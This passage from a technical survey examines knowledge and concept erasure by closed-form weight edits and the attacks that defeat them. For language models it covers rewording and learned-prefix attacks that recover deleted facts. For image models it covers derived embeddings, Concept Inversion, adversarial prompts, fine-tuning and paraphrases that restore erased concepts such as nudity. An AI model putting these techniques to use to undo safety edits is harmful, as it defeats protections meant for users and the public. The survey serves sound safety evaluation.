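Patil and colleagues then changed what the edit optimises. In their best defence, the edit also flattens the word scores at the intermediate layers, so that no answer stands out there. This cut the 38% to 2.4%. The rewording attack still succeeded 28% of the time, so they tried data augmentation, adding paraphrases of each question to the edit, but the attack then succeeded 29.3% of the time. The augmented edit worked against the exact paraphrases it included, but failed if the attacker's wording differed at all. Stronger edits blocked more rewordings but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 percentage points.

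### One learned prefix for a thousand facts

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, November 2026) presents MEMENTO, which learns one short prefix that makes an edited model answer as it did before the edits, so it needs no new search for each question. Baser, Yeo and colleagues train the prefix on 1,000 edited facts without changing the edited weights, then place it before prompts about 1,000 other edited facts. One version of the prefix consists of vectors that need not correspond to any text (soft inputs), and the other consists of ordinary tokens that anyone could type.

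They tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and method, the soft prefix recovered 80.07% of the held-out facts and the text prefix 49.0%. A soft prefix trained on a model edited by one method also worked on models edited by the others, with average recovery between 74% and 83%.

The learned prefix can't simply be supplying the answers itself, because it is the same for all 1,000 test facts and its training never included their answers. Anything specific to a test subject therefore has to come from the rest of the prompt or the model's weights. By contrast, a prefix trained to produce "Seattle" for the Space Needle would show only that a model can repeat what someone gives it.

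The prefix could still teach the model something general, such as to answer at once or to guess a nationality from the sound of a name. Baser and colleagues also tried their prefixes on unedited models, and the average share of correct answers, as judged by another language model, rose from 35.8% to 55.1%. So part of the effect comes from better prompting. An attacker gets the fact whether the prompt reverses the edit or just draws out the fact more effectively, so the deletion is no safer, but the result is weaker evidence about what the edit left behind. Testing the prefixes on a model that had never learned the facts would show how many correct answers come from guessing, but the study compares only edited and unedited models.

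Baser and colleagues count a recovery when the edited model's most likely next token matches the original model's, whether or not the original was right. The unedited models' output began with the reference answer for only 14.6% of prompts on GPT-2 XL, 19.5% on GPT-J and 29.1% on Llama 3, so many of the matches are probably wrong answers or filler words such as "the". The 80% figure is good evidence that the models' earlier behaviour returns on facts outside the training set, but not that 80% of true facts leak.

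To train the prefix, the attacker also needs access to the edited weights and the original answers to many edited facts. Training the soft version used the original model's predictions as well. Once trained, the text version works through an ordinary interface.

Measurements inside the MEMIT-edited models fit the overlap formula. With the soft prefix in place, the size of the edit's contribution, $\|\Delta k'\|$, fell by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3, because the prefix changed the keys that the edit multiplies. But the contribution fell about as much for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so this drop can't fully explain the recovery of the others.

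The study did not test ROME, and all five methods it tested start from MEMIT's keys and targets, so it doesn't measure how an edit with exact equality would perform. But exact equality at $k_*$ would not by itself stop this attack, because a prefix can give the matrix a different key.

### What equality at one key proves

ROME's equation guarantees that one matrix maps $k_*$ to $v_*$, and the overlap formula gives the exact change in that matrix's output for every other key. Neither limits what the rest of the model does with that output. Certifying deletion in Patil and colleagues' sense would require a proof that the old answer stays out of the candidate set for every attack in a stated class. ROME's equation applies to one averaged key, so it doesn't provide that proof even for the prompt the editor had in mind.

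The edit doesn't destroy the old association either. Since $\hat W$ is $W$ plus a rank-one matrix, anyone who works out that matrix can subtract it and recover $W$ exactly. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) approximately reversed chosen edits without the original model by shrinking entries in the strongest components of the edited matrix. Their method worked on edits made with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but it requires knowing the edited subjects and relations. They developed it to repair models after malicious edits, but it could also undo a deletion.

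A closed-form edit can guarantee more than ROME does. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies $W$ from the left by a matrix $D$ chosen so that $m^\top D = 0$, where $m$ is the old output for the fact being removed. The new output for any key $k$ is $DWk$, and $m^\top DWk = 0$, so no prompt, paraphrase or learned prefix can make this matrix produce any component along $m$ again. Because $D$ has no inverse, nobody can recover $W$ from $DW$ by undoing the multiplication.

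This property holds for every possible input, but only at one matrix. Proving that $m$ is gone from that block's output therefore doesn't prove that the model can't say "Seattle", because the answer may still reach the final layer through other matrices or through the running vector that bypasses the edited block. The edit also removes $m$ from the output for any other fact that used it, and each further deletion can remove another direction.

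## Unified Concept Editing and the embedding that undoes it

ZeroUnlearn multiplies a weight matrix from the left, which changes the matrix's output. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a closed-form method for image models that researchers still use as a baseline, multiplies from the right, which is equivalent to changing the matrix's input. UCE uses the same factor for every matrix it edits, so the whole edit is equivalent to one linear change to the prompt's embeddings. Someone who can supply embeddings can usually reverse that change exactly.

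### The objective and its solution

Gandikota and colleagues designed UCE to do several jobs with one formula. Besides erasing concepts, it can tone down sensitive ones or balance the gender of the people that a model draws for "CEO". To erase a concept, the developer supplies its embedding $c_i$ and the embedding $a_i$ of an anchor. For the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, the anchor is "art". The developer can also list embeddings $p_j$ whose keys and values should stay as they are. UCE then finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

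$$\sum_i \|Wc_i - W_{old}\,a_i\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j \|Wp_j - W_{old}\,p_j\|^2 + \lambda_2\|W - W_{old}\|^2.$$

The two sums are the usual least-squares terms for erasure and preservation, and the third term penalises any change to the matrix. Gandikota and colleagues' main objective has only the two sums. The version with the third term comes from Gong, Chen and colleagues' *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which sets both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.1. The third term is partly a technical necessity. Without it, the solution requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse if the listed embeddings don't span the whole embedding space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) points out that the extra term guarantees that the inverse exists.

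Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W_{new} = W_{old}M, \qquad M = \Big(\sum_i a_i c_i^\top + S\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^\top + S\Big)^{-1},$$

where $S = \lambda_1\sum_j p_jp_j^\top + \lambda_2 I$ collects the preservation and regularisation terms. $W_{old}$ comes out as a common factor because every target in the objective is an original output, meaning $W_{old}$ times some embedding. The debiasing version of UCE has the same property, since its target is $W_{old}$ times a weighted sum of embeddings. ROME and MEMIT generally don't, because they find their targets by gradient descent.

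The edit works well on ordinary tests. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten everyday objects one at a time, without a preservation list, and generated 500 images per class. An image classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of the images on average, down from 78.2% before the edits. For golf balls the rate fell from 97.4% to 0.8%. Garbage trucks had the highest rate after the edit, at 14.8%. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%.

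The damage appears when many concepts are erased. Gandikota and colleagues also erased artists' styles from a pool of 1,000 and preserved the rest. They measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated images and real photographs (lower is better). FID rose from 14.49 to 15.09 with 100 artists erased, but to 72.40 with 500. Zhang and colleagues prove one reason preservation is imperfect. When a preserved embedding overlaps with an erased one, as measured by the matrix in the formula, the preserved embedding's output must move by at least the corresponding fraction of the erased concept's shift.

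### One matrix for every layer

$M$ depends on embeddings and the two regularisation weights but not on $W_{old}$, so it is the same matrix for the keys and values in every edited layer. If the columns of $Y$ are a prompt's token embeddings, an edited layer computes $W_{old}MY$, which is exactly what the original layer would compute from $MY$.

If both models start from the same noise, and the edited one receives $Y$ while the original receives $MY$, they produce the same image apart from rounding errors. No text enters the network before the first cross-attention layer, so the queries there are identical. The keys and values are identical too, so the layer's outputs match, and so does everything up to the next cross-attention layer. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the network and to every denoising step. A developer could get the same behaviour without editing any weights, by multiplying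 the text encoder's output by $M$ before it reaches the image network.

At each step, Stable Diffusion normally runs the network once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the results. The edit affects both runs, so the original model gives the same image as the edited model only if $M$ also multiplies the embeddings of the empty prompt.

The equivalence fails if text reaches the image network by any route the edit doesn't cover. Kumar and colleagues describe UCE as an update to "chosen" cross-attention layers, and a related method, LocoEdit, restricts the edit to the parts of the network most responsible for a concept. The remaining layers still receive $Y$, and no single replacement prompt reproduces this mixture of $Y$ and $MY$. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, the text vectors change from layer to layer, so replacing $Y$ with a fixed $MY$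 at the entrance isn't equivalent to the edit there either.

An edit can also avoid the common factor by design. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) rotate each layer's output instead, so that $W_{new} = QW_{old}$. The rotation $Q$ depends on the layer's own weights, so it differs between layers, and an input that reverses it in one layer will generally not reverse it in another. That rules out the exact reversal that UCE allows, though an embedding that comes close in all the layers may still exist.

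### Restoring the original response

Suppose $M$ has an inverse, and give the edited model the vector $M^{-1}c$, where $c$ is the embedding of an erased concept. Every edited layer then computes

$$W_{old}MM^{-1}c = W_{old}c,$$

the original response. This vector is the derived embedding. Multiplying all the token embeddings of "a golf ball on a beach" by $M^{-1}$ restores the response to the whole prompt. The calculation needs no search and no example images. It also doesn't conflict with the equations that define UCE, because $M^{-1}c$ is not one of the listed embeddings.

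The two-dimensional golf-ball layer shows where such a vector can lie. $W_{old}$ is again the identity matrix, "golf ball" is $c = (1, 0)$ and the anchor is $a = (0, 1)$. With no preserved concepts and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

to two decimals. The edited layer sends $c$ to about $(0.09, 0.91)$, which leaves a residual of about 0.13. To get $(1, 0)$ out, the first input number has to be 11, because the layer keeps only an eleventh of it. The layer then also adds 10 to the second number, so that one has to start at $-10$. The derived embedding is $(11, -10)$, which is nearly 15 times as long as $c$ and about 14 away from it.

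Less regularisation pushes the derived embedding further out, to $(101, -100)$ when $\lambda_2 = 0.01$. In the limit $\lambda_2 \to 0$, $M$ becomes the matrix $A$ from the first golf-ball example, whose first output number is always zero, and no vector restores the response. More regularisation brings the derived embedding closer, to $(2, -1)$ when $\lambda_2 = 1$, but the edit is then weak, since it sends $c$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$.

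With one erased concept and no preserved ones, the general formula is

$$M^{-1}c = c + \frac{\|c\|^2}{\lambda_2 + c\cdot a}\,(c - a).$$

The derived embedding is the concept's embedding shifted directly away from the anchor's. The shift exaggerates the difference between the two by just enough for the edit to cancel the exaggeration. Preserved concepts change the size of the shift but not its direction.

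The formula also shows that $(11, -10)$ is so far from $c$ partly because the concept and the anchor are at right angles. With a more similar anchor, $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the same $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the derived embedding is about $(1.22, -0.67)$, only 0.70 from $c$. Reducing the regularisation moves it only slightly farther away, to $(1.25, -0.75)$ in the limit. So if related concepts have overlapping embeddings, redirecting a concept to a close relative may leave the derived embedding near $c$.

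The regularisation guarantees that the inverse inside the formula for $M$ exists, but not that $M$ itself has an inverse. $M$ is normally invertible, and in the single-concept case it fails to be only if $c \cdot a$ is exactly $-\lambda_2$, which would be a coincidence. Some exact edits, including one from Zhang and colleagues, can make $M$ singular by design, and $M^{-1}c$ then doesn't exist.

### RECE's formula for the same vector

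Gong and colleagues' method, RECE, uses derived embeddings to strengthen a UCE edit. They look for the vector $c'$ whose outputs in the edited layers come closest to the original outputs for $c$:

$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \|W_i^{new}c' - W_i^{old}c\|^2,$$

where $i$ runs over all the key and value matrices. The solution is

$$c' = \Big(\sum_i W_i^{new\top}W_i^{new}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{new\top}W_i^{old}\Big)c.$$

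This looks like a compromise, since one vector has to suit many layers at once. For a UCE edit no compromise is necessary. Write $G = \sum_i W_i^{old\top}W_i^{old}$ and substitute $W_i^{new} = W_i^{old}M$. The first bracket becomes $M^\top GM$ and the second becomes $M^\top G$, so

$$c' = (M^\top GM)^{-1}M^\top Gc = M^{-1}G^{-1}(M^\top)^{-1}M^\top Gc = M^{-1}c.$$

The smallest possible error is zero, and $M^{-1}c$ achieves it.

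The last step requires $G$ to have an inverse, which it does when the original matrices don't all map the same nonzero embedding to zero. Li and colleagues observe that these matrices usually have full rank, and a single full-rank matrix with at least as many outputs as inputs is enough to meet this condition. If the condition failed, RECE's formula would be undefined, but $M^{-1}c$ would still restore the original response.

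The formula needs $W_{old}$, and anyone who has $W_{old}$ and the rest of the network can run the unedited model instead. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, are public. The formula is therefore of little use as an attack. It is more useful to the developer, because it proves that the edited network can still generate the concept and gives a way to find the next vector to erase.

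### The loop of deriving and erasing

RECE starts with a UCE edit. It then derives an embedding that brings the concept back, redirects that embedding to the anchor with the same closed-form update, and repeats both steps. On one graphics card, RECE took 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE alone and about an hour for ESD, a fine-tuning method.

Erasing the exact derived embedding badly damaged unrelated images. Gong and colleagues therefore add a penalty $\mu\|c'\|^2$ to the search, which gives

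$$c' = \Big(\mu I + \sum_i W_i^{new\top}W_i^{new}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{new\top}W_i^{old}\Big)c.$$

Gong and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem that erasing a zero vector leaves the weights unchanged, and conclude that a shorter $c'$ should do less harm. The theorem covers only the zero vector, and the conclusion doesn't always hold. In the two-dimensional example with $\mu = 0.1$, the penalised vector is about $(0.50, -0.41)$, far shorter than $(11, -10)$. Yet erasing it changes the layer's output for the anchor's own embedding by 0.77, compared with 0.06 for the long vector. The penalty did help in their experiments. As they raised $\mu$, unrelated images matched their captions better and stayed closer to the original model's images.

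The penalty also means that $c'$ no longer restores the full response. The edited layer in the example turns $(0.50, -0.41)$ into about $(0.05, 0.04)$, which is nothing like $(1, 0)$. With $\mu = 0.001$ the vector is $(9.01, -8.18)$ and the output is $(0.82, 0.01)$, much closer. (The real matrices have a different scale, so the same values of $\mu$ can act quite differently there. Gong and colleagues show that their penalised embedding still brought back the erased content.)

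This affects the decision about when to stop erasing. Gong and colleagues ran five rounds of erasure on nudity, generating an image from the current derived embedding before each round. The content had disappeared by the fourth image, and they chose a checkpoint just before that, since further erasure would only harm the model. But those images came from penalised embeddings, and their failure to bring back the concept doesn't show that the exact vector would fail too.

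The algebra suggests that the exact vector would succeed. In the proof of their theorem, Gong and colleagues write each round as the previous matrix times a new factor, so after $T$ rounds

$$W_{new} = W_{old}M_0M_1\cdots M_T.$$

If every factor has an inverse, so does the product, and multiplying $c$ by the product's inverse gives an embedding that restores the original response. In the example, a second round that exactly erases $(11, -10)$ creates a new derived embedding at about $(-235, 236)$. More rounds can move this embedding far without ever eliminating it.

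### The cost to unrelated images

FID was 1.82 after UCE erased nudity and 2.82 after RECE did, measured against the original model's images for 30,000 everyday captions. Gong and colleagues used LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, to compare paintings from the original model with those made after each method erased Van Gogh's style. The difference for Van Gogh prompts rose from 0.25 under UCE to 0.31 under RECE, as intended. For other artists, it rose from 0.05 to 0.08.

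The averages hide one large failure, on garbage trucks. RECE cut their recognition rate from UCE's 14.8% to zero, but accuracy on the other nine objects fell from 78.7% to 65.4%. RECE used the same weak penalty, $\mu = 0.001$, for garbage trucks and churches because UCE had trouble with both. For churches, the recognition rate fell from 8.4% to 2.0%, and accuracy on other objects didn't suffer (80.2% before, 80.5% after). The loss of accuracy on other objects evidently depends on the concept being erased, and neither the theorem nor the choice of $\mu$ predicts it. A later comparison, *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), also reports that RECE harmed general concepts, although RECE resisted one attack slightly better than the paper's own method.

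The number of rounds behind these results is not entirely clear. In the conference version, Gong and colleagues give five rounds for unsafe content and ten for artistic styles. Another version of the paper gives three for unsafe content and one for artistic styles, but the same figures for attacks and image quality.

### What the attacks found

Gong and colleagues tested both edits with three methods that search for adversarial prompts. UnlearnDiff and P4D need access to the edited model, and P4D also uses an unedited one for comparison. Ring-A-Bell builds its prompts without access to the edited model. The tests used nudity prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and an automatic detector judged the results. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows:

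| Search method | Access to the edited model | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiff | Yes | 79.58 | 65.49 |
| P4D | Yes | 80.28 | 64.79 |
| Ring-A-Bell | No | 33.10 | 13.38 |

The paper mentions 143 prompts, but all six percentages fit a total of 142. If the total is 142, replacing UCE with RECE reduced the number of successful attacks from 113 to 93 for UnlearnDiff, from 114 to 92 for P4D, and from 47 to 19 for Ring-A-Bell. RECE's improvement is modest when the attacker has the weights and proportionally much larger when the attacker doesn't.

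Fine-tuning methods were not clearly better. UnlearnDiff succeeded 66.20% of the time against ESD and 65.49% against Concept Ablation, which changes all the weights of the denoising network instead of only the key and value matrices. P4D succeeded 60.56% of the time against Concept Ablation, somewhat less often than against RECE. The attacks date from 2023 and the base model from 2022, so these figures show how the methods compared then, not how a current model would fare.

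The edits sometimes failed even without an attack. Gong and colleagues ran all 4,703 I2P prompts unaltered, and the detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. Many people had written such prompts for the original model without trying to evade an edit, and the embeddings of their prompts weren't on the list.

### Supplying an embedding and typing a prompt

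None of these attacks uses the derived embedding. They all produce text prompts, and there may be no prompt whose embedding is $M^{-1}c$. The encoder gives each prompt a fixed set of embeddings, and the vocabulary and prompt length are limited, so text can reach only finitely many points in a continuous space. Text encoders also commonly normalise their output, which keeps the length of each embedding vector within a limited range. The example's vector, which is 15 times as long as the embedding of "golf ball", would probably lie outside that range.

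If $M$ has an inverse and the edit covers every route by which text enters the model, someone who can supply embeddings can make the edited model do anything the original could. But the existence of $M^{-1}c$ does not show what a user who can only type text can make it do.

A user typing a prompt doesn't need that exact vector. The edited model treats a prompt with embeddings $Y$ as the original would treat $MY$, so the user only needs a prompt whose $MY$ would make the original draw a golf ball. Many embeddings have that effect, and a vector's direction may matter more than its length. When Sun and colleagues halved all the key and value weights in a model, it still drew a cat much as before, but a small rotation of each layer's output changed the animal noticeably. In the example, a vector of length 1 that points towards $(11, -10)$ gives an output in exactly the right direction, at about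 a fifteenth of the original size. Whether a real model would still draw the object from such a weak signal would need to be tested, since halving the weights is a much milder change.

To certify a UCE edit for typed text, a developer would have to prove that no prompt's embeddings, after multiplication by $M$, make the original model draw the erased concept. The proof would have to cover the text encoder and the whole denoising network, which are both nonlinear. Neither UCE nor RECE includes such a proof, and RECE's loop doesn't check whether any prompt has embeddings near the vectors it erases.

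Without a proof, the evidence that an edit is safe is only as strong as the search for prompts that defeat it. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) tested several edits of SDXL-Turbo, a faster relative of the older models, with prompts from UnlearnDiff. UCE had the lowest attack success rate on one of four concepts and the second lowest on two others, although it had been relatively weak on ordinary prompts. The paper attributes such reversals to the attack's poor transfer between models and calls for tests built for SDXL-Turbo. A low success rate with prompts developed for another model may therefore reflect the prompts more than the edit.

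A search over embeddings doesn't have to produce words. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) test both UCE and RECE with adversarial prompts and learned embeddings, and point out that embeddings give an attacker a larger and more flexible space to search than prompts do.

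## Independent tests of erased image models

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, searched for embeddings that would defeat seven erasure methods, including UCE, ESD and Concept Ablation. To their knowledge, these were all the methods published for Stable Diffusion by 19 September 2023. Their attack, Concept Inversion, brought back erased concepts for all seven methods by adding one new word to the edited model's vocabulary, without changing any of its weights.

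### One new word

The attack builds on Textual Inversion, a technique for giving an image model a word for something of the user's own, such as a particular dog. To recover an object, Pham and colleagues collected 30 example images and invented a word with its own vector $v$. They added noise to an image, put the new word in the prompt and had the edited model predict the noise. Gradient descent then adjusted $v$ over 1,000 steps to reduce the average error:

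$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, v, t)\|^2.$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy, compressed image at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of that noise. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed. A vector that helps the model remove noise from pictures of French horns also tends to make it draw French horns.

The attacker needs the edited weights to compute gradients, and must be able to supply a vector instead of text. Pham and colleagues excluded retraining, which they considered a trivial way to restore a concept.

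They generated 500 images per object and ran an image classifier on them. For UCE, the classifier recognised the erased object in the following percentages of images:

| Object | Unedited model | UCE, ordinary name | UCE, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.3 | 0.4 | 99.4 |
| Parachute | 96.2 | 1.6 | 94.2 |
| Garbage truck | 83.2 | 16.4 | 89.6 |
| Chain saw | 68.6 | 0.0 | 43.6 |
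| Tench (a fish) | 79.6 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Golf ball | 96.2 | 0.2 | 18.6 |
| Average of all ten | 77.9 | 2.9 | 59.4 |

UCE erases French horns and golf balls with equations of the same form, and both edits look nearly perfect when the prompt uses the object's ordinary name. The edits differ only in the search results. Even the golf-ball figure is a lower limit, since a longer search or better example images might recover more.

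For artistic styles, 50 people used a five-point scale to rate how well generated pictures matched real works by the same artist. The average rating across the seven methods rose from 1.31 with the artist's name to 3.7 with the learned word.

The derived embedding $M^{-1}c$ enters the model after the text encoder. Concept Inversion inserts its vector before the encoder, where an ordinary word's embedding would go, so the edited matrices receive only outputs of the encoder. The encoder's normalisation therefore doesn't protect the edit. There may still be no sequence of real words that produces a similar output.

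Pham and colleagues also took embeddings learned on models edited to erase Van Gogh's style and put them into the original model, which produced that style too. They conclude that the edits work like a filter on certain inputs. An unedited model presumably has many inputs that produce Van Gogh's style, and an edit that redirects a few leaves the others usable.

### Recovery or new learning

The learned vector might be carrying information from the example images into the model, in which case the attack would succeed even against a model that had truly lost the concept. Some of the figures support this. The learned embedding for garbage trucks did better on the edited model than the ordinary name did on the unedited one, so the 30 photographs evidently added some information.

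As a control, Pham and colleagues trained two small image models from scratch on handwritten digits, one without any zeros, and used Textual Inversion to try to learn a word for zero in each. As a second control, they tried to learn words for four film characters in ordinary Stable Diffusion. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in LAION-5B, a large public collection of images from the web, while Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099 appear rarely or not at all. In both experiments, Textual Inversion worked much worse for concepts that were missing or rare in the training data.

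The digit experiment is the cleaner of the two because the experimenters knew exactly what the model had seen. But its evidence is sample images rather than recognition rates, and a digit model has far less material to build from than Stable Diffusion. Having seen sixes and nines also gives a model some information about zeros, even if it has never seen one. The controls make it unlikely that the learned vector supplies a French horn by itself, but they don't show what share of the 59.4% comes from the photographs.

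Concept Inversion recovered no churches or English springer spaniels after erasure with Forget-Me-Not, another of the seven methods. This is rough evidence that a learned vector can't make a model draw just anything. But Pham and colleagues found that models in which the attack failed sometimes also drew unrelated things badly. The attack would fail on a damaged network whether or not it still stored the concept.

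### Tests through text and images

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested UCE and RECE on ten objects and three artistic styles, using several kinds of input. The team was not fully independent, since it included Gandikota and Bau, who had helped create UCE, but it still reported unfavorable results for UCE.

Lu and colleagues used 100 images and 3,000 steps to learn each embedding, more than Pham and colleagues did. They used UnlearnDiff for adversarial prompts. In the inpainting test, they covered the middle of a picture of the erased concept and had the model fill the gap. In the completion test, the original model began an image and the edited model finished it. The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier recognised the concept. Lu and colleagues report baseline results for the unedited model only for the image-based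 tests.

| Input | What the tester needs | Unedited | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary name | Typed text | – | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Learned embedding | Weights, and a way to enter vectors | – | 71.2 | 58.2 |
| Adversarial prompt | Weights to find it, typed text to use it | – | 26.8 | 7.2 |
| Inpainting | A way to supply an image | 77.7 | 69.1 | 68.2 |
| Completion after 5 of 50 steps | The original model and control of the sampler | 78.0 | 42.7 | 36.5 |
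| Completion after 10 of 50 steps | The original model and control of the sampler | 78.0 | 62.1 | 45.4 |

RECE's extra rounds helped a great deal against adversarial prompts and much less against learned embeddings. This fits the algebra, in which each round moves the derived embedding without eliminating it. The 7.2% is also far below the rate Gong and colleagues found with the same attack in their own test of RECE, which used a different concept and detector, so an attack success rate for one concept is weak evidence about untested concepts.

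The inpainting figures are weak evidence that erasure failed. The mask was a 225-by-225-pixel square in a 512-by-512 image, so about 81% of the picture stayed visible, and the classifier judged the whole picture. Lu and colleagues also tested gradient ascent, a crude form of training that pushes a model away from images of the concept. It scored 0.6% on the learned-embedding test but 61.7% on inpainting, probably because the classifier recognised most objects from the unmasked part. CLIP similarity, an automatic score of how well an image matches a description, is a better measure here because they calculated it only inside the mask. It fell from 29.5 for the unedited model to 26.9 for UCE and 26.3 for RECE, compared with 22.7 for STEREO, a fine-tuning method that trains against adversarial prompts.

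Gradient ascent and STEREO resisted learned embeddings, keeping recognition of erased concepts below 7%, but their accuracy on unrelated concepts was only about 52% each, compared with 75.0% for UCE and 71.7% for RECE.

Lu and colleagues also tried a probe that adds extra random noise after every denoising step, which requires control of the sampler but no optimised prompt. Recognition rose to 21.9% for UCE and 13.0% for RECE. However, they generated 24 images per prompt and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept. If each ordinary UCE image had an independent 4.4% chance of showing the concept, at least one of 24 images would show it about 66% of the time. Repeated attempts alone could therefore account for the increase.

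### Why a partial image escapes the theorem

If a UCE edit covers every cross-attention layer, the edited network processes a prompt's embeddings $Y$ as the original would process $MY$. The edit's equations don't include the unfinished image, which the network also receives at each step.

The network processes the image through other weights, which the edit does not change. These include the weights that turn image positions into queries and the layers that process the image without using the text. They can complete a golf ball if its outline is already in the image.

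Lu and colleagues used an empty prompt as UCE's anchor. If the edit had worked perfectly, the embeddings of "golf ball" would have become those of the empty prompt. Given a half-finished image of a golf ball, the edited model would then do exactly what the original does with the same image and no text. It might well complete the ball, even though every equation in the edit still held. Running the original model on those unfinished images with an empty prompt would measure how much of the 42.7% comes from the image alone.

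The completion test is limited as evidence about safety because the tester obtained the unfinished image from the unedited model, and anyone who has that model can let it finish the image. Like Deng and colleagues' audit, the test still shows that the edit did not remove the network's ability to draw the concept.

### Retraining the edited model

A theorem about edited weights also stops applying when someone changes those weights again. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used two methods to fine-tune models edited with UCE and ESD. DreamBooth, a standard personalisation method, trained the network itself on example images of the concept for 500 steps. The other method reversed ESD's training objective for about 200 steps, so that training moved the model towards the concept. Restoring the cassette player took about 245 seconds with DreamBooth and about 369 seconds with the reversed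 objective, on a single consumer graphics card.

Averaged over ten objects, recognition in the UCE models rose from 11.24% to 58.25% with DreamBooth and to 48.80% with reversed ESD, compared with 74.88% before any edit. (The text of the paper gives 59.03% for reversed ESD, but the ten individual results average 48.80%.)

Golf balls distort these averages. Liu and Zhang's UCE edit barely worked on them, and the classifier still recognised them in 68.50% of images, although Pham and colleagues measured 0.2% for the same object and method. DreamBooth then reduced Liu and Zhang's figure to 15.00%. Without golf balls, the UCE average rises from 4.9% to 63.1% with DreamBooth and to 44.2% with reversed ESD.

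The objection about new learning is more serious here than for Concept Inversion, because DreamBooth is designed to add new concepts to a model. After DreamBooth, recognition of chain saws reached 98.50%, compared with 77.25% for the unedited model, and the similarity score for Caravaggio's style was 0.884, compared with 0.233. Scores above the unedited model's suggest that the training images supplied part of the result. Liu and Zhang describe the concepts as dormant, but supporting that description would require a comparison with a model that had never learned them. The training target in their formula for reversed ESD also seems to come from the unedited weights. If so, the procedure partly copies the concept back from the original model.

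The distinction matters little to someone who releases weights publicly, since a few minutes of training restores the object either way. Neither fine-tuning result applies to a hosted model whose users can only enter prompts.

### Prompts that anyone can type

A user can describe a golf ball without naming it, as a small, dimpled white ball on a tee. Writing such a prompt requires no weights, vectors or search. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, report that these paraphrases consistently get past existing closed-form edits. They attribute the failure to the edits' representing a concept by the text encoder's response to a few short phrases that contain its name.

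Their alternative, PURE, is also a closed-form edit, but it is based on the outputs of the cross-attention layers during image generation. The idea is that "golf ball" and a description of one have different text embeddings but produce similar activity in these layers, because both prompts lead to an image of the same thing. PURE collects the outputs over a short run of denoising steps, for phrases to forget and phrases to keep, then computes a single linear projection of the key and value weights from them. In tests on ten concepts, including styles and fictional characters, Moon and colleagues report less leakage under paraphrased and adversarial prompts than with earlier methods.

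Preserving other concepts can also weaken a text-based edit. In one of Moon and colleagues' examples, Pikachu reappears as the list of concepts to keep grows, while the activation-based edit continues to suppress it. But PURE's list is also finite, so its equations don't cover a paraphrase that produces unlisted activations.

*OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that UCE suppressed a concept more often when prompts were reworded but still named it. The study redirected "cat" to "dog" in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a vision-language model to check the images for cats. One set of 100 prompts used simple templates such as "a photo of a cat", and another 100 used different sentence structures, such as "I spotted a cat near a window." After the UCE edit, cats appeared in 54% of the images from the templates and 38% of those from the reworded prompts. The unedited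 model drew cats in 96% and 99% of the images, respectively.

So UCE did better on the less familiar wording, though the templates were the ones Zheng and colleagues used to train their own method, not UCE's list. The 54% on plain prompts that name the animal is more striking. This may be partly because the embeddings of other words in the prompt also carry information about the cat, and the edit doesn't list those words. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that common subjects are harder to erase than the rarer ones in most safety tests.

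At each denoising step, they also compared the edited model's next update with the one the original model would make to the same image for the safe prompt. UCE reduced this difference, but a substantial part remained at every stage. For a UCE edit that covers all the text layers, the two updates can differ only because $MY$ differs from the safe prompt's embeddings, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the residual and the unlisted tokens on the image.

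Zheng and colleagues' own method, which fine-tunes the model on images it reaches during sampling, left cats in 0% and 1% of the images. They offer no formal guarantee and exclude image inputs and retraining from their threat model.

Any user can also try to recover an erased concept by prompting in another language, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Zheng and colleagues tested an ESD-style fine-tuned edit on Z-Image, a newer model that accepts Chinese prompts. After the edit, cats still appeared in 14% of images from template prompts and 52% of images from a mixed set of 100 reworded English prompts and 100 Chinese ones. The rate for the Chinese prompts would be 90% if the rate for the reworded English prompts were still 14%, but both rates could equally be 52%. They didn't test UCE or any similar edit on Z-Image.

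### Closed-form edits on newer models

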